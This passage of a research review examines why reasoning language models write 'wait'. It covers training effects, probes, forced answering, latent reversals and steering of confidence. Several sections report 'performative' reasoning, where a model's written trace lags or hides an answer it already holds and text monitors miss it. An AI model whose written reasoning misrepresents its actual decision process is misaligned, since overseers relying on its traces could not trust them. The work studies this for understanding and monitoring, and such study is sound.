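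Fine-tuning can also largely remove the habit. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions. They counted a trace as backtracking if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "wait", "let me reconsider" or "alternatively". The original model backtracked in every trace. They then fine-tuned it on traces from a larger model, Kimi K3. Only 11% of those traces contained such a phrase, and the fine-tuned model backtracked in 13% of its own. Further training on its own correct answers raised this to only 15%.

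The student's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 42.8% over the same training, although it had almost stopped writing these phrases. When Aneesh and colleagues told the first fine-tuned version to consider alternatives, it wrote the phrases 2.4 times as often but became no more accurate. Kimi K3 was shown the correct product and asked for a concise format when it wrote its traces, so it had little reason to reconsider. The student copied this style even though it was not given the answer.

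In OLMo-3's public checkpoints, "wait" appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during ordinary pretraining, but 4.03 times after mid-training. Mid-training is a later stage that uses a more selective mix of data, which in this case included reasoning traces. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems also rose during this stage, from almost nothing to 35.7%. A model that can't attempt a solution has little occasion to recheck one, so the traces may not be the only reason "wait" became more frequent.

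Not every "wait" was a reconsideration. Human annotators judged only 15 of 27 occurrences in Kou and colleagues' sample to be reflective after mid-training, compared with 2 of 27 before it.

Zero-RL could behave differently in much larger models. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied it to a trillion-parameter model and report that self-checking and a human-sounding style emerged without any human-written reasoning examples. But as Kou and colleagues point out, *Ring-Zero* doesn't give how often the base model already wrote "wait". Without that figure, readers can't tell whether training introduced the word or made it more common.

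### When reinforcement learning multiplies or erases the word

Reinforcement learning can greatly change how often a model writes "wait" if it already uses the word. Under OLMo-3's zero-RL recipe, RL-Zero, the rate rose from about 5 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17 and ended at about 12. The share of occurrences written "Wait," with a comma fell from 89% to 38%. Chains such as "Wait, wait" became nearly twice as common, and the average sentence that began with the word shrank from 11.8 to 6.1 words. On one problem that the model solved both before and after this training, the number of occurrences rose from 10 to 36. The 36 include "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates something already correct.

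The largest increase was on easy problems. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the rate rose from 4.62 to 17.10 per 1,000 tokens, while on the much harder AIME 2024 it rose from 5.03 to 7.37. If the word mainly expressed doubt about the answer, one would expect a larger increase on the harder problems.

The same model wrote "wait" only 0.22 times per 1,000 tokens on science and engineering questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where the prompt began with five worked examples. The subject matter probably doesn't explain the low rate, because a small Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's traces wrote the word 4.10 times per 1,000 tokens on the same questions. The worked examples may have set a different style, which the RL-Zero model followed. Both results favour the learned-style reading, though they are overall rates and don't show what prompts any particular "wait".

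Other recipes have different effects. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own recipe, which had no penalty for drifting away from the base model. The rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas it had risen to 1.58 times at the same step of the released run. When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, as in OLMo-3 Think, the rate hardly changed.

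In another experiment, Kou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which didn't originally use "wait", to write the word by fine-tuning it on 512 correct traces with sentences that opened with "Wait,". The fine-tuned model wrote it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. They had predicted that reinforcement learning would make the word even more common, but after 400 steps it didn't appear once in about 3 million tokens.

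Length is an unlikely cause of the word's disappearance. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the 3,072-token limit and earned no reward, so training favoured shorter answers, but the word also disappeared when the researchers raised the limit to 8,192 tokens. In a parallel run, they planted "Next," instead of "Wait," and about 12% of it survived. This training recipe removed most of both planted habits, but it removed "wait" more completely. Perhaps "wait" did nothing useful in the planted traces, where it only opened sentences.

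### Does "wait" still follow errors?

Kou and colleagues ran the planted-error test, described earlier, on OLMo-3 before, during and after RL-Zero, to compare how often "wait" followed faulty and correct versions of the same partial solution. Before RL-Zero, "wait" followed 47.1% of the faulty versions and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards, it followed 73.7% and 25.4%. Sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so "wait" became a better indicator of an error. The researchers had predicted instead that the word would lose its connection to errors as it became more common. The criterion (c) fell from 0.46 to 0.01, so the model also wrote "wait" more readily in general.

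The chance that a step followed by "wait" is wrong depends on how common errors are. Suppose that one step in ten is wrong, so 1,000 steps include 100 errors and 900 correct steps. After RL-Zero, "wait" follows about 74 of the errors and 229 of the correct steps. That chance is therefore 74 / (74 + 229), or about 24%. This is well above the 10% error rate for all steps, but about three-quarters of the steps followed by "wait" are still correct.

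For the model before RL-Zero, the same calculation gives 21%, so the training made a "wait" only slightly stronger evidence of an error. The absence of a "wait" became better evidence that a step was correct, because the trained model missed fewer errors. The chance that a step with no "wait" after it was wrong fell from 7% to 4%.

The meaning of the word "wait" therefore depends on which version of a model wrote it. In the larger OLMo-3.1 32B Think, where reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, the d′ for revision markers as a group fell from 0.97 to 0.86, a change that could be due to chance. The test covers only planted arithmetic errors, which may be easier to spot than a model's own reasoning errors.

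### Inserting the word, and the judge that got the trend wrong

To test whether "Wait," causes corrections or only follows errors, Kou and colleagues inserted it after correct steps, at points where the model had originally continued without revising anything. For comparison, they inserted the neutral word "Next,". A program then checked whether the model gave a different value for the quantity it had just calculated.

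"Wait," changed no more values than "Next,". The difference at the end of RL-Zero was −1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.5 to 2.0. Kou and colleagues consider this result uninformative because the program that flagged the changes was unreliable. When another language model checked 50 of the flagged changes, it confirmed only five.

The result was different when a language model acted as judge. By its labels, the fully trained model revised the step after 20.8% of inserted "Wait,"s and 5.5% of inserted "Next,"s. The rate for "Hold on," was 21.3%, about the same as for "Wait,", so any real effect probably isn't specific to one word. But the insertion test is inconclusive, because this judge was unreliable too. It found only 27% of the revisions in 40 passages that human experts had labelled.

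The same judge also got the direction of a trend wrong. Ten annotators with doctoral-level training agreed on labels for 60 sentences, some from the OLMo-3 base model and some from late in RL-Zero. By their labels, weighted to represent all sentences, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By the judge's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, because the judge labeled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. A second judge's labels showed a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%, close to the annotators' result.

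The first judge's agreement with the humans on individual sentences was reasonable (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It would probably have passed a check of average agreement, but its errors were concentrated in one model, which was enough to reverse the comparison. The same problem could affect other research that uses automated labels, including d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's counts of strategy shifts and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's backtracking scores. But the human sample is small, and the 95% interval for the later figure runs from 4.4% to 36.0%.

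### Why origin doesn't settle function

The training histories strongly favour the learned-style reading of where "wait" comes from. Whether a model writes "wait" depends mostly on whether its training text contained the word, and much less on how hard its problems are or how well it solves them.

However, a word learned from training text can still carry information. In reasoning traces, "wait" often comes just before a correction. A model can predict such text better if it detects mistakes, so it may learn to recognise errors as well as to write the word. Base models also seem to have part of this ability already, since researchers have found directions in their activations that trigger backtracking in the models fine-tuned from them. The planted-error results fit this account, because OLMo-3 learned the word from training text and still wrote it much more often after errors.

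They don't show that low confidence prompted the word "wait", because the model might instead have detected a wrong sum earlier in the text.

The evidence for where "wait" comes from is also limited. Kou and colleagues' zero-RL runs used English mathematics problems and models of at most 32 billion parameters, all from the Qwen and Mistral families. The models they compare differ in both data and training recipe, and most recipes were run only once. A stronger test would repeat OLMo-3's mid-training without the reasoning traces and check whether "wait" still appeared.

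They also didn't trace DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that started the debate. Its base wrote "wait" at least occasionally before reinforcement learning, so the "aha moment" most likely came from training that made an existing word more frequent. Confirming this would require counting how often the base wrote it. The word's origins may become harder to study in newer models, because their bases often use it already. All four Qwen3.5 bases that Kou and colleagues tested wrote "wait" about once or twice per 1,000 tokens before any post-training.

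## Tracking a model's preferred answer while it reasons

Even if a model learned to write "wait" from its training text, it may use the word mostly when its answer is changing. To check this, researchers need to know which answer the model prefers at each point in a trace, including long stretches where the text names no answer. They mainly use probes and forced answering.

### How the two methods work

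A probe can track a model's preferred answer by learning from the activations of many traces to predict the answer each trace ended with. Boppana and colleagues first tried a probe that used the activations at a single token. For DeepSeek-R1, it predicted the model's final choice among four options only 31.9% of the time, averaged over all points in a trace, when chance was about 28%. They then used an attention probe, which takes in the activations from every token so far and learns how much weight to give each one. This probe reached 88.0%. Apparently the model represents its answer at only some tokens, and the probe has to find them.

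In forced answering, researchers cut off the model's reasoning at some point, add an end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of an answer, and record which answer the model then gives. If they do this after each of five sentences and get B, B, B, C and C, the model's preferred answer changed at the fourth sentence, regardless of what the model wrote there.

Forced answering shows what the model would answer if it had to stop now, while the probe predicts what it will answer at the end. If a model favours B but its reasoning is bound to lead it to C, an ideal probe would predict C from the start and never show the change of mind. When a real probe's prediction shifts, the model's preference may have changed, or its final answer may just have become easier to predict.

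### What forced answers can miss

Forced answering interrupts the model at points where it would not have stopped, which may affect its answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of a trace. On multiple-choice questions, the small model Qwen3-4B changed its answer an average of 3.59 times per trace. Only 0.61 of those changes per trace lasted for several sentences. Some of the brief changes may have been real wavering, but because the unfiltered count is about six times higher, the method is a poor guide to what happened at any one sentence.

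Boppana and colleagues found that, in two of the smaller models they tested, forced answers became worse during the second half of the trace at predicting the final answer, when one would expect them to improve. They suspect that these models produced a plausible answer from whatever calculation they were in the middle of.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the answers a forecasting model gave when forced to answer before any reasoning with the answers it usually gave after reasoning freely. The two matched on 67% of questions. The comparison can't show whether the mismatches on the remaining third were changes of mind or effects of the forced format.

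### What probes can miss

A probe that appears to find a model's decision may only be detecting the next word, because the activations just before a model names an option must contain whatever it needs to write that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on artificial reasoning problems with several candidate answers. They took traces in which Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate before reaching the right one, and examined the token just before that name. A probe trained to predict the candidate about to appear was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. A probe trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing, a difference that could be due to chance.

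The second probe was accurate only just before the final answer appeared. Its accuracy was at chance 16 tokens before the model's conclusion named the answer, and 85.7% one token before.

Han and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3-8B on ordinary multiple-choice questions, using an attention probe like Boppana and colleagues'. The probe for the final answer beat a constant guess by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next option to be mentioned beat it by only 23.0. Even before the text had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe beat a constant guess by 40.2 points. The model, the task and the type of probe all differ between the two experiments, so it isn't clear which of them reversed the result. An attempt at a matched comparison failed because some of the probes didn't train properly, and their failure isn't evidence that the information is missing.

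A probe might also work out the answers itself instead of reading the model's. Boppana and colleagues found that a probe trained on random labels scored at chance, but such a probe would score at chance on new questions in any case. Han and colleagues have better evidence from 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong. Their probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was following the model.

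Even a good probe doesn't show that the model would give the decoded answer if asked. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models did arithmetic in writing and were asked for their answers partway through. They usually didn't give the correct answer consistently until near the end. The paper recommends comparing any probe's answer with the one the model gives when asked at the same point, and checking whether the model's answer lasts.

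### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues used both methods on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B and added a third, in which a separate language model read each trace up to a given point and predicted the final answer from the text alone. The researchers instructed this model not to solve the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet lean towards an option. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

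On the easy set, the probe and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, long before the text monitor could. On the hard set, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident but the text doesn't reveal it. They measure this by how differently the accuracy of the probe and the text monitor changes over a trace. A value near zero means the two improve together. R1 scored 0.417 on the easy set and 0.012 on the hard one.

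The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. The probe was trained only on the easy set, and on hard questions it was also less reliable for this model, with an average accuracy of 50.7% compared with 67.8% for R1.

Some gap between the probe and the text monitor is unavoidable, because the monitor has nothing to read before the trace begins, while the activations already reflect the question. The monitor's instructions also favoured "N/A" over an early guess. Stopping the model early gives better evidence that much of the text added little to accuracy. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, they saved 68% of the tokens on the easy set and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the hard set, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

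Difficulty also depends on the model. The full R1 model already had the answer to many of the easy questions at the start of the trace. In the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe began near chance on the same questions and improved sharply only in the second half.

### Do reconsiderations mark a change in the preferred answer?

Boppana and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than the one in their abstract, that moments such as backtracking occur "almost exclusively in responses where probes show large belief shifts". The text monitor labelled three kinds of event: reconsideration (questioning earlier reasoning), realisation (having a new insight) and backtrack (explicitly correcting something). The researchers then separated traces in which the probe gave the final answer at least 90% throughout from all other traces. The table gives the number of events per paragraph-long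 step on the easy set.

| Event | R1, always confident | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, always confident | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtrack | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All events | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

R1 produced one event every 50 steps in traces where the probe showed high confidence throughout, and one every 22 steps in the other traces. The paper also gives overall rates of 0.038 events per step for R1 and 0.089 for GPT-OSS. Together with the table, these rates imply that about 15% of R1's events and 10% of GPT-OSS's came from the consistently confident traces. Most events occurred in the other traces, partly because those traces contain most of the steps.

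The table also sorts traces by confidence rather than by shifts in belief, so a trace in which the probe stayed at 70% throughout would count as less confident even though nothing shifted. Difficulty is also a problem, as it was for hedges, because questions on which R1's confidence is high from the start are probably easier and leave less to reconsider. The labels also depend on wording, because the monitor's instructions were to find genuine changes of course but gave "Wait," "Actually," and "Hmm" as examples of what to look for.

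Boppana and colleagues tested whether events were more common in the ten steps after a shift, which they defined as a change of 20% in the probe's top probability between two steps. For R1, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after a shift on the easy set, but not on the hard set. Shifts were not much more likely after an event on either set. For GPT-OSS on the easy set, 59% of windows after a shift contained a reconsideration, compared with 35% of windows that did not follow a shift. On the hard set, reconsiderations were less common after a shift. Some GPT-OSS results also suggested that the words came before the shift. These patterns changed considerably with the length of the window and the size of the shift, and the researchers conclude that there is no consistent order.

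These models therefore seem to reconsider about twice as often per step in traces where they are less sure of the answer. This is some evidence that reconsidering isn't pure habit, because a habit unrelated to confidence would give similar rates in both groups of traces. It doesn't show that a particular "wait" marks a change in the preferred answer, and in R1 about one event in seven occurred while the probe's confidence stayed high.

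### When the answer settles

Forcing a model to answer after every sentence shows in more detail how its preferred answer develops. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this with three models and found that confidence in the final answer usually rises in one jump. For GPT-OSS-20B on Math500, the largest single-sentence rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. It came after 13–23% of the tokens in a Gemma model and 43–68% in GPT-OSS-20B, so its position depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the questions.

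Before the boundary, the models often favored another answer with fairly high confidence and then dropped it. Traces with these real reversals were more than twice as long as traces without them. After the boundary, GPT-OSS-20B kept hedging and rechecking, but its preferred answer hardly ever changed. This is consistent with late markers being a learned style, though earlier ones may still reflect revised uncertainty.

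However, Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning had greatly raised the model's confidence in the correct answer. This excludes failed traces, where Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found most of the late bursts of backtracking. The later text still has some effect on the answer. When the researchers altered half of the numbers after the boundary, the answer changed in 28% of traces, compared with 73% when they altered half of the numbers before it and removed the later text.

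How often a model changes its answer depends heavily on the task. Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 32% of queries, but this is an average over four different tasks. After they filtered out brief flips, the answer changed at least once on 76.5% of mathematics problems, 33% of multiple-choice questions and 1.2% of questions about which software tool to use. The model therefore usually decided early when choosing a tool, but not when solving mathematics problems.

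How often models change their answer while reasoning also varies with their training. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning, mostly on commonsense and analytical questions. Models fine-tuned on R1's traces changed their answer 65% of the time. Models trained with reinforcement learning did so 24% of the time, about as often as ordinary chat models (25%). In the fine-tuned models, the probability of the final answer often rose sharply only near the end of the trace. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also warn that an unchanged answer doesn't prove the reasoning merely justified it after the fact, because the model may have considered alternatives and returned to its first choice. The probability of QwQ-32B's final answer changed noticeably during some traces even when the answer stayed the same.

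Models seldom replace an answer once they have written it down. In 84–89% of the traces that Cheng and colleagues examined, the model proposed only one distinct answer, though it proposed that answer five to nine times on average.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the text of each reasoning step with the activations in nine models. They converted the activations directly into word probabilities and counted a model as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 30%. On 61.9% of steps, this measure agreed with whether the text had already stated the correct answer. The figure is hard to interpret because a model that had settled on a wrong answer would count as uncommitted. More than half of the mismatches came from steps during which the probability barely moved. The committed answer never changed during these steps, largely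 because of how the researchers selected them. A stronger result is that accuracy barely changed when they replaced the text of these steps with text from elsewhere.

### Reversals without any words

Some models reason without writing anything, by passing their activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. This is called latent reasoning. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied one such model, the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes, so it can produce an answer after any of them. Researchers can therefore read its preferred answer without using a probe or stopping it in a way it didn't encounter in training.

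The researchers gave Huginn 260 questions with four options each, in 25 different orders, and recorded the probability of every option after each of 30 passes. They counted a reversal if one option led for at least three passes in a row, and a different option later led for at least three and became the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases. For example, when asked what starfish are, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

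Cases with a reversal were 34% more accurate than the rest. This must be a relative difference, because the new answer was right in 52% of reversals, and a gap of 34 percentage points would put the other cases at 18%, which is worse than guessing. A relative difference puts them at about 39%. Written traces with a change of strategy were usually less accurate than those without one.

In 72% of reversals, the model abandoned the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but their percentages for the three wrong options add up to 100%, so the fair comparison is 33%. Either the model never abandoned a correct answer or the table leaves those cases out. Reversals could not have lowered accuracy if there were no such cases, but if the table omits them, readers need to know how common they were to judge how much reversing improved accuracy.

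The definition also sets no minimum lead. Early on, Huginn spreads its probability almost evenly, yet an option that is barely ahead for three passes would still count as a settled preference. Some of the 32% may therefore resemble the first drift of evidence in the dot task, before a person commits to an answer, more than a change of mind.

Still, the result shows that a language model can switch from one leading answer to another without a revision marker, since Huginn writes nothing in between. Counts of revision markers can miss such reversals. But the evidence comes from one small model of an unusual design, and it doesn't show how often models such as R1 make unmarked reversals between the words of a trace.

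### Confidence in right and wrong traces

If a model's confidence reflects the quality of its reasoning, it should rise more in traces that end with the right answer. Studies seem to conflict on this, mainly because they measure two different kinds of confidence.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied models that can read images. At each point in a reasoning trace, they forced the model to answer and recorded the probability of what would become its final answer. On visual mathematics problems, this probability rose at nearly the same rate in right and wrong traces. The method itself produces some rise, because the researchers always tracked the final answer, but it doesn't require the rates to be similar.

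Welch and colleagues attribute the rise to the text itself, because a model that has reasoned its way to "3 inches" can easily predict "3 inches". To test this, they hid every mention of the final answer in a trace and measured the answer's probability again. They scored how well the probability ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On one set of questions about images, the score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Hiding the answer raised the score to 0.475, while hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On the mathematics problems, hiding the answer helped much less.

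Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, found that confidence rises more in right traces, but they measured token confidence, which is how strongly the model favours a few candidates for the next word. Their formula averages over the 20 likeliest tokens:

C = −(1/20) Σ log pⱼ.

With only two candidates, an even split gives a value of 0.69, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 2.31. The value is high when the runners-up are very unlikely, whatever the word is about. Wang and colleagues collected 512 traces for each of 30 competition problems from four models. Between the first and last tenth of a trace, this measure rose in right traces and either rose less or fell in wrong ones. Difficulty may explain some of the difference, since a problem that a model never solves contributes only wrong traces.

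In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) used the same measure on a small model fine-tuned on R1's traces. They trained a network to separate right traces from wrong ones using only the sequence of confidence values. The network worked best on values from near the end of a trace.

These findings are compatible, because a model can be equally committed to its final answer in right and wrong traces yet write more predictable text at the end of the right ones. For instance, a successful trace may end with the model restating a result, while a failing one may end with it still trying new approaches. The studies also used different models and tasks, and none compared the two measures on the same traces. They describe broad trends over a trace, which reveal little about the model's confidence just before it writes "wait".

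### Decoding from a model and from neurons

Kiani and colleagues' classifier resembles a probe, and Peixoto and colleagues' experiment resembles forced answering, because the monkey had to respond as soon as the dots vanished. An experimenter who stops a monkey's trial can't see how it would have continued, but researchers can stop a model's trace after every sentence and still know how the full trace ended.

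A model, like a brain, may not use information that a classifier can decode from it. To test what the activations at one token affect, Han and colleagues replaced the activations from just before the model named one candidate with those from just before it named another in the same trace. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. But its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a replacement. This was an exploratory test of one small model at one layer, so the answer may well depend on activations elsewhere.

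Other interventions suggest that some early information does affect the outcome. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes could predict answers on most tasks before the model had written any reasoning, and steering along the probe's direction reversed answers far more often than steering in unrelated directions. However, the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed the answer then without altering any earlier decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) also used steering to test whether an early signal influences a model's decision to use a software tool.

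## Interventions that raise or lower a model's tendency to reconsider

Probes and forced answers can show that a model tends to be less sure of its answer when it reconsiders, but they can't show that the lower confidence causes it to reconsider. To test that, researchers have to change the model's confidence and see whether it reconsiders more or less often. Some do this by steering, which alters the model's activations. Others alter only the text, by banning words like "wait" or by adding them where the model was about to stop.

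### How steering works

Most steering directions come from a difference of means. Researchers collect activations from two groups of moments, such as answers that a model gave with high and low confidence, average each group, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(h, high confidence) − mean(h, low confidence)

Here h is one layer's activations at one token. In a real model h contains thousands of numbers, but suppose it had only two. If the high-confidence average is (3, 1) and the low-confidence average is (1, 2), the direction is the difference between them, (2, −1). Adding half of it to an activation of (2, 2) gives (3, 1.5), which is closer to the high-confidence average. Subtracting half of it instead moves the activation closer to the low-confidence average.

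While the model writes, the software adds a multiple of the direction v to the activations at a chosen layer, either at one token or at every new token. If the multiple is too large, the text becomes incoherent. The direction also reflects anything else that differs between the two groups. For example, if confident answers tend to come late in a trace, the direction will partly represent lateness.

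### A direction that the base model already has

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a reasoning model fine-tuned from it on R1's traces. GPT-4o marked the places where the reasoning model backtracked in 300 traces. The researchers averaged the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each of these places, usually around the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the overall average. They did this separately for each model, using the base model's activations as it read the same traces.

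Adding either direction made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither had this effect on the base model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. So the base model already represents something that comes shortly before a reconsideration, and fine-tuning seems to have connected it to the behaviour.

It isn't clear what the signal represents. The direction from the base model doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so it probably does more than promote those words. But it was present at many tokens where no backtracking followed, and absent before some reconsiderations. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

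They also found that adding random noise made "wait" more common, though much less so than their direction did. An intervention may therefore increase "wait" simply by disturbing the model.

### Features active just before "wait"

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), Troitskii, Pal and colleagues looked for such signals without deciding in advance what they should represent. Using the same kind of reasoning model and its base, they trained a crosscoder, which breaks the activations of both models into 32,768 features. They estimated how much switching off each feature just before the model's first "wait" would change the probability of that word. They then studied the 50 features that raised this probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

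Researchers steered individual features that promote or suppress the word "wait" while a model looked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Strengthening the features that promote "wait" often produced only strings of the word. The features that suppress it had more varied effects, and some made the model start again from an earlier step, say that it didn't know, or wrap up. A model can therefore restart or express doubt even as "wait" becomes less likely, so counting the word will miss some reconsiderations.

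Troitskii and colleagues also steered four of the features, one at a time, on 100 mathematics problems. All four made the responses longer, by 21% to 45%. Accuracy was 81% without steering, 79% to 84% with the three features that suppress "wait", and 61% with the one that promotes it. One feature is too few to show that promoting "wait" generally lowers accuracy.

### Steering with a direction fitted to stated confidence

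Cheng and colleagues started from a measure of confidence, which neither of these experiments did. They used 9,424 traces from three models on five sets of questions. In most traces, the model proposed the same answer several times. The next word was "Wait", "But" or another backtracking word after 52% to 62% of non-final proposals, depending on the model, but after no more than 2% of final ones. The probability of such a word is therefore a rough measure of whether the model is about to continue.

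The researchers asked for a confidence rating after each proposal and split the proposals at the median rating. Using 100 proposals from each half, they computed the difference of means at the last token of the rating request. They then added this direction at the end of a proposal, without a rating request in the text, and measured the probability of a backtracking word. For comparison, they computed a second direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones.

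The table shows the effects of pushing each direction down and up. The first pair of numbers is the change in the probability of a backtracking word, in percentage points. The second pair is the change in stated confidence on the 0-to-9 scale.

| Model | Direction fitted to | Backtracking word, down / up | Stated confidence, down / up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Stated confidence | +36 / −22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
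| Olmo 3 32B Think | Stopping | +26 / −30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Stated confidence | +42 / −22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Stopping | +40 / −24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Stated confidence | +40 / −34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Stopping | +43 / −38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the direction fitted to backtracking itself, but the latter barely changed stated confidence. This asymmetry is consistent with confidence being one of the inputs to the decision to reconsider. Confidence ratings rose less than they fell, partly because many were already near 9.

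Pushing in opposite directions along the same line had opposite effects, so random disturbance can't explain these results. The confidence and stopping directions are almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 near the layers where the confidence direction worked best. When Cheng and colleagues converted Olmo's confidence direction into words, its two ends gave words like "questionable" and "flawless". The low end of the stopping direction gave "However" and "But".

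The researchers tested two other explanations. One was that the ratings only reflected how likely the next word was to be a backtracking word. A direction fitted to that probability had little effect on stated confidence, so the two are at least partly separate. The other was that the confidence direction represented position in the trace, since ratings tend to rise along it. When the researchers matched the high- and low-confidence proposals for position, the direction kept about 89% of its effect on backtracking.

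The table somewhat overstates the effect of both directions, because it reports the best of five versions of each, fitted to different sets of questions. For Olmo, the total change in the probability of a backtracking word ranged from 24 to 59 points, depending on which set was used to find the confidence direction.

### Effects on the rest of the trace

A model might write "wait" less often but still recheck in other words, so Cheng and colleagues let the models continue from proposals in the middle of a trace, steering at every new token. At the best steering strength for each model, raising confidence shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average and removed 4.18 later proposals. Lowering it added 2,511 tokens and 4.75 proposals. Overall accuracy changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points in any model.

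Only a narrow range of strengths was useful. When the researchers tripled the strength that worked best for raising Qwen's confidence, its accuracy fell by 13.6 points and its responses became longer instead of shorter.

Steering also changed how confident the text sounded. When it made Olmo sound more confident, the model no longer expressed doubt about its answer to the competition problem described at the start. It wrote "So I'll go with 107" and stopped. When steering made Qwen sound less confident, the model went back to a chemistry question it had been about to answer.

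Steering from the first token is riskier, because the model hasn't yet worked anything out. A weak push towards confidence shortened responses by 8% to 20%, but lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy, but shortened responses by only about half as much or less. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early confidence makes a model overconfident at steps where reconsidering would help. *Reflection Steering* (2026) proposes that such losses occur because the activity behind reflection overlaps with activity that supports useful reasoning. Its method separates the two before intervening, and shortened reasoning by an average of 16.9% across six combinations of model and task.

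### More willing to change, but no better at choosing when

Average accuracy can hide corrections and new mistakes that cancel out, so Cheng and colleagues looked at proposals on questions where the model had given both right and wrong answers. The table pools their counts for the three models and treats changing a wrong answer as a hit and losing a right one as a false alarm.

| Confidence | Wrong answers changed | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
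|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered | 27.8% | 18.3% | 11.2% | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Not steered | 23.7% | 16.3% | 8.9% | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Raised | 18.8% | 13.0% | 6.9% | 0.60 | 1.18 |

Steering changed the model's criterion for giving up an answer but left its sensitivity, or how well it told right answers from wrong ones, almost unchanged. A model with lowered confidence gave up more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. The differences are small and the right and wrong proposals came from different questions, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, the shift in criterion explains how steering can change the length of a trace so much with little effect on its accuracy.

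We would expect the same pattern if a person's bound for reversing a choice moved but their evidence did not improve. The pattern also suggests that making a model equally more doubtful of every answer is a poor way to get it to correct itself.

### Confident activations and confident words

A model reads its own text, so confident wording might reduce backtracking as much as steering its activations toward confidence does. To compare the two, Cheng and colleagues took proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word. They reworded the proposal confidently, added a sentence such as "Therefore, my final answer is X", or steered the model's activations at the proposal's last token.

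Steering lowered the probability of the backtracking word by 48, 70 and 71 percentage points in the three models, while the added sentence lowered it by only 3, 14 and 31. But the added sentence raised the share of traces that stopped within 128 tokens by 15.9, 27.3 and 44.2 points, compared with 10.5, 15.6 and 26.2 for steering. So steering at one token often removed the expected "wait" without making the model stop soon afterwards.

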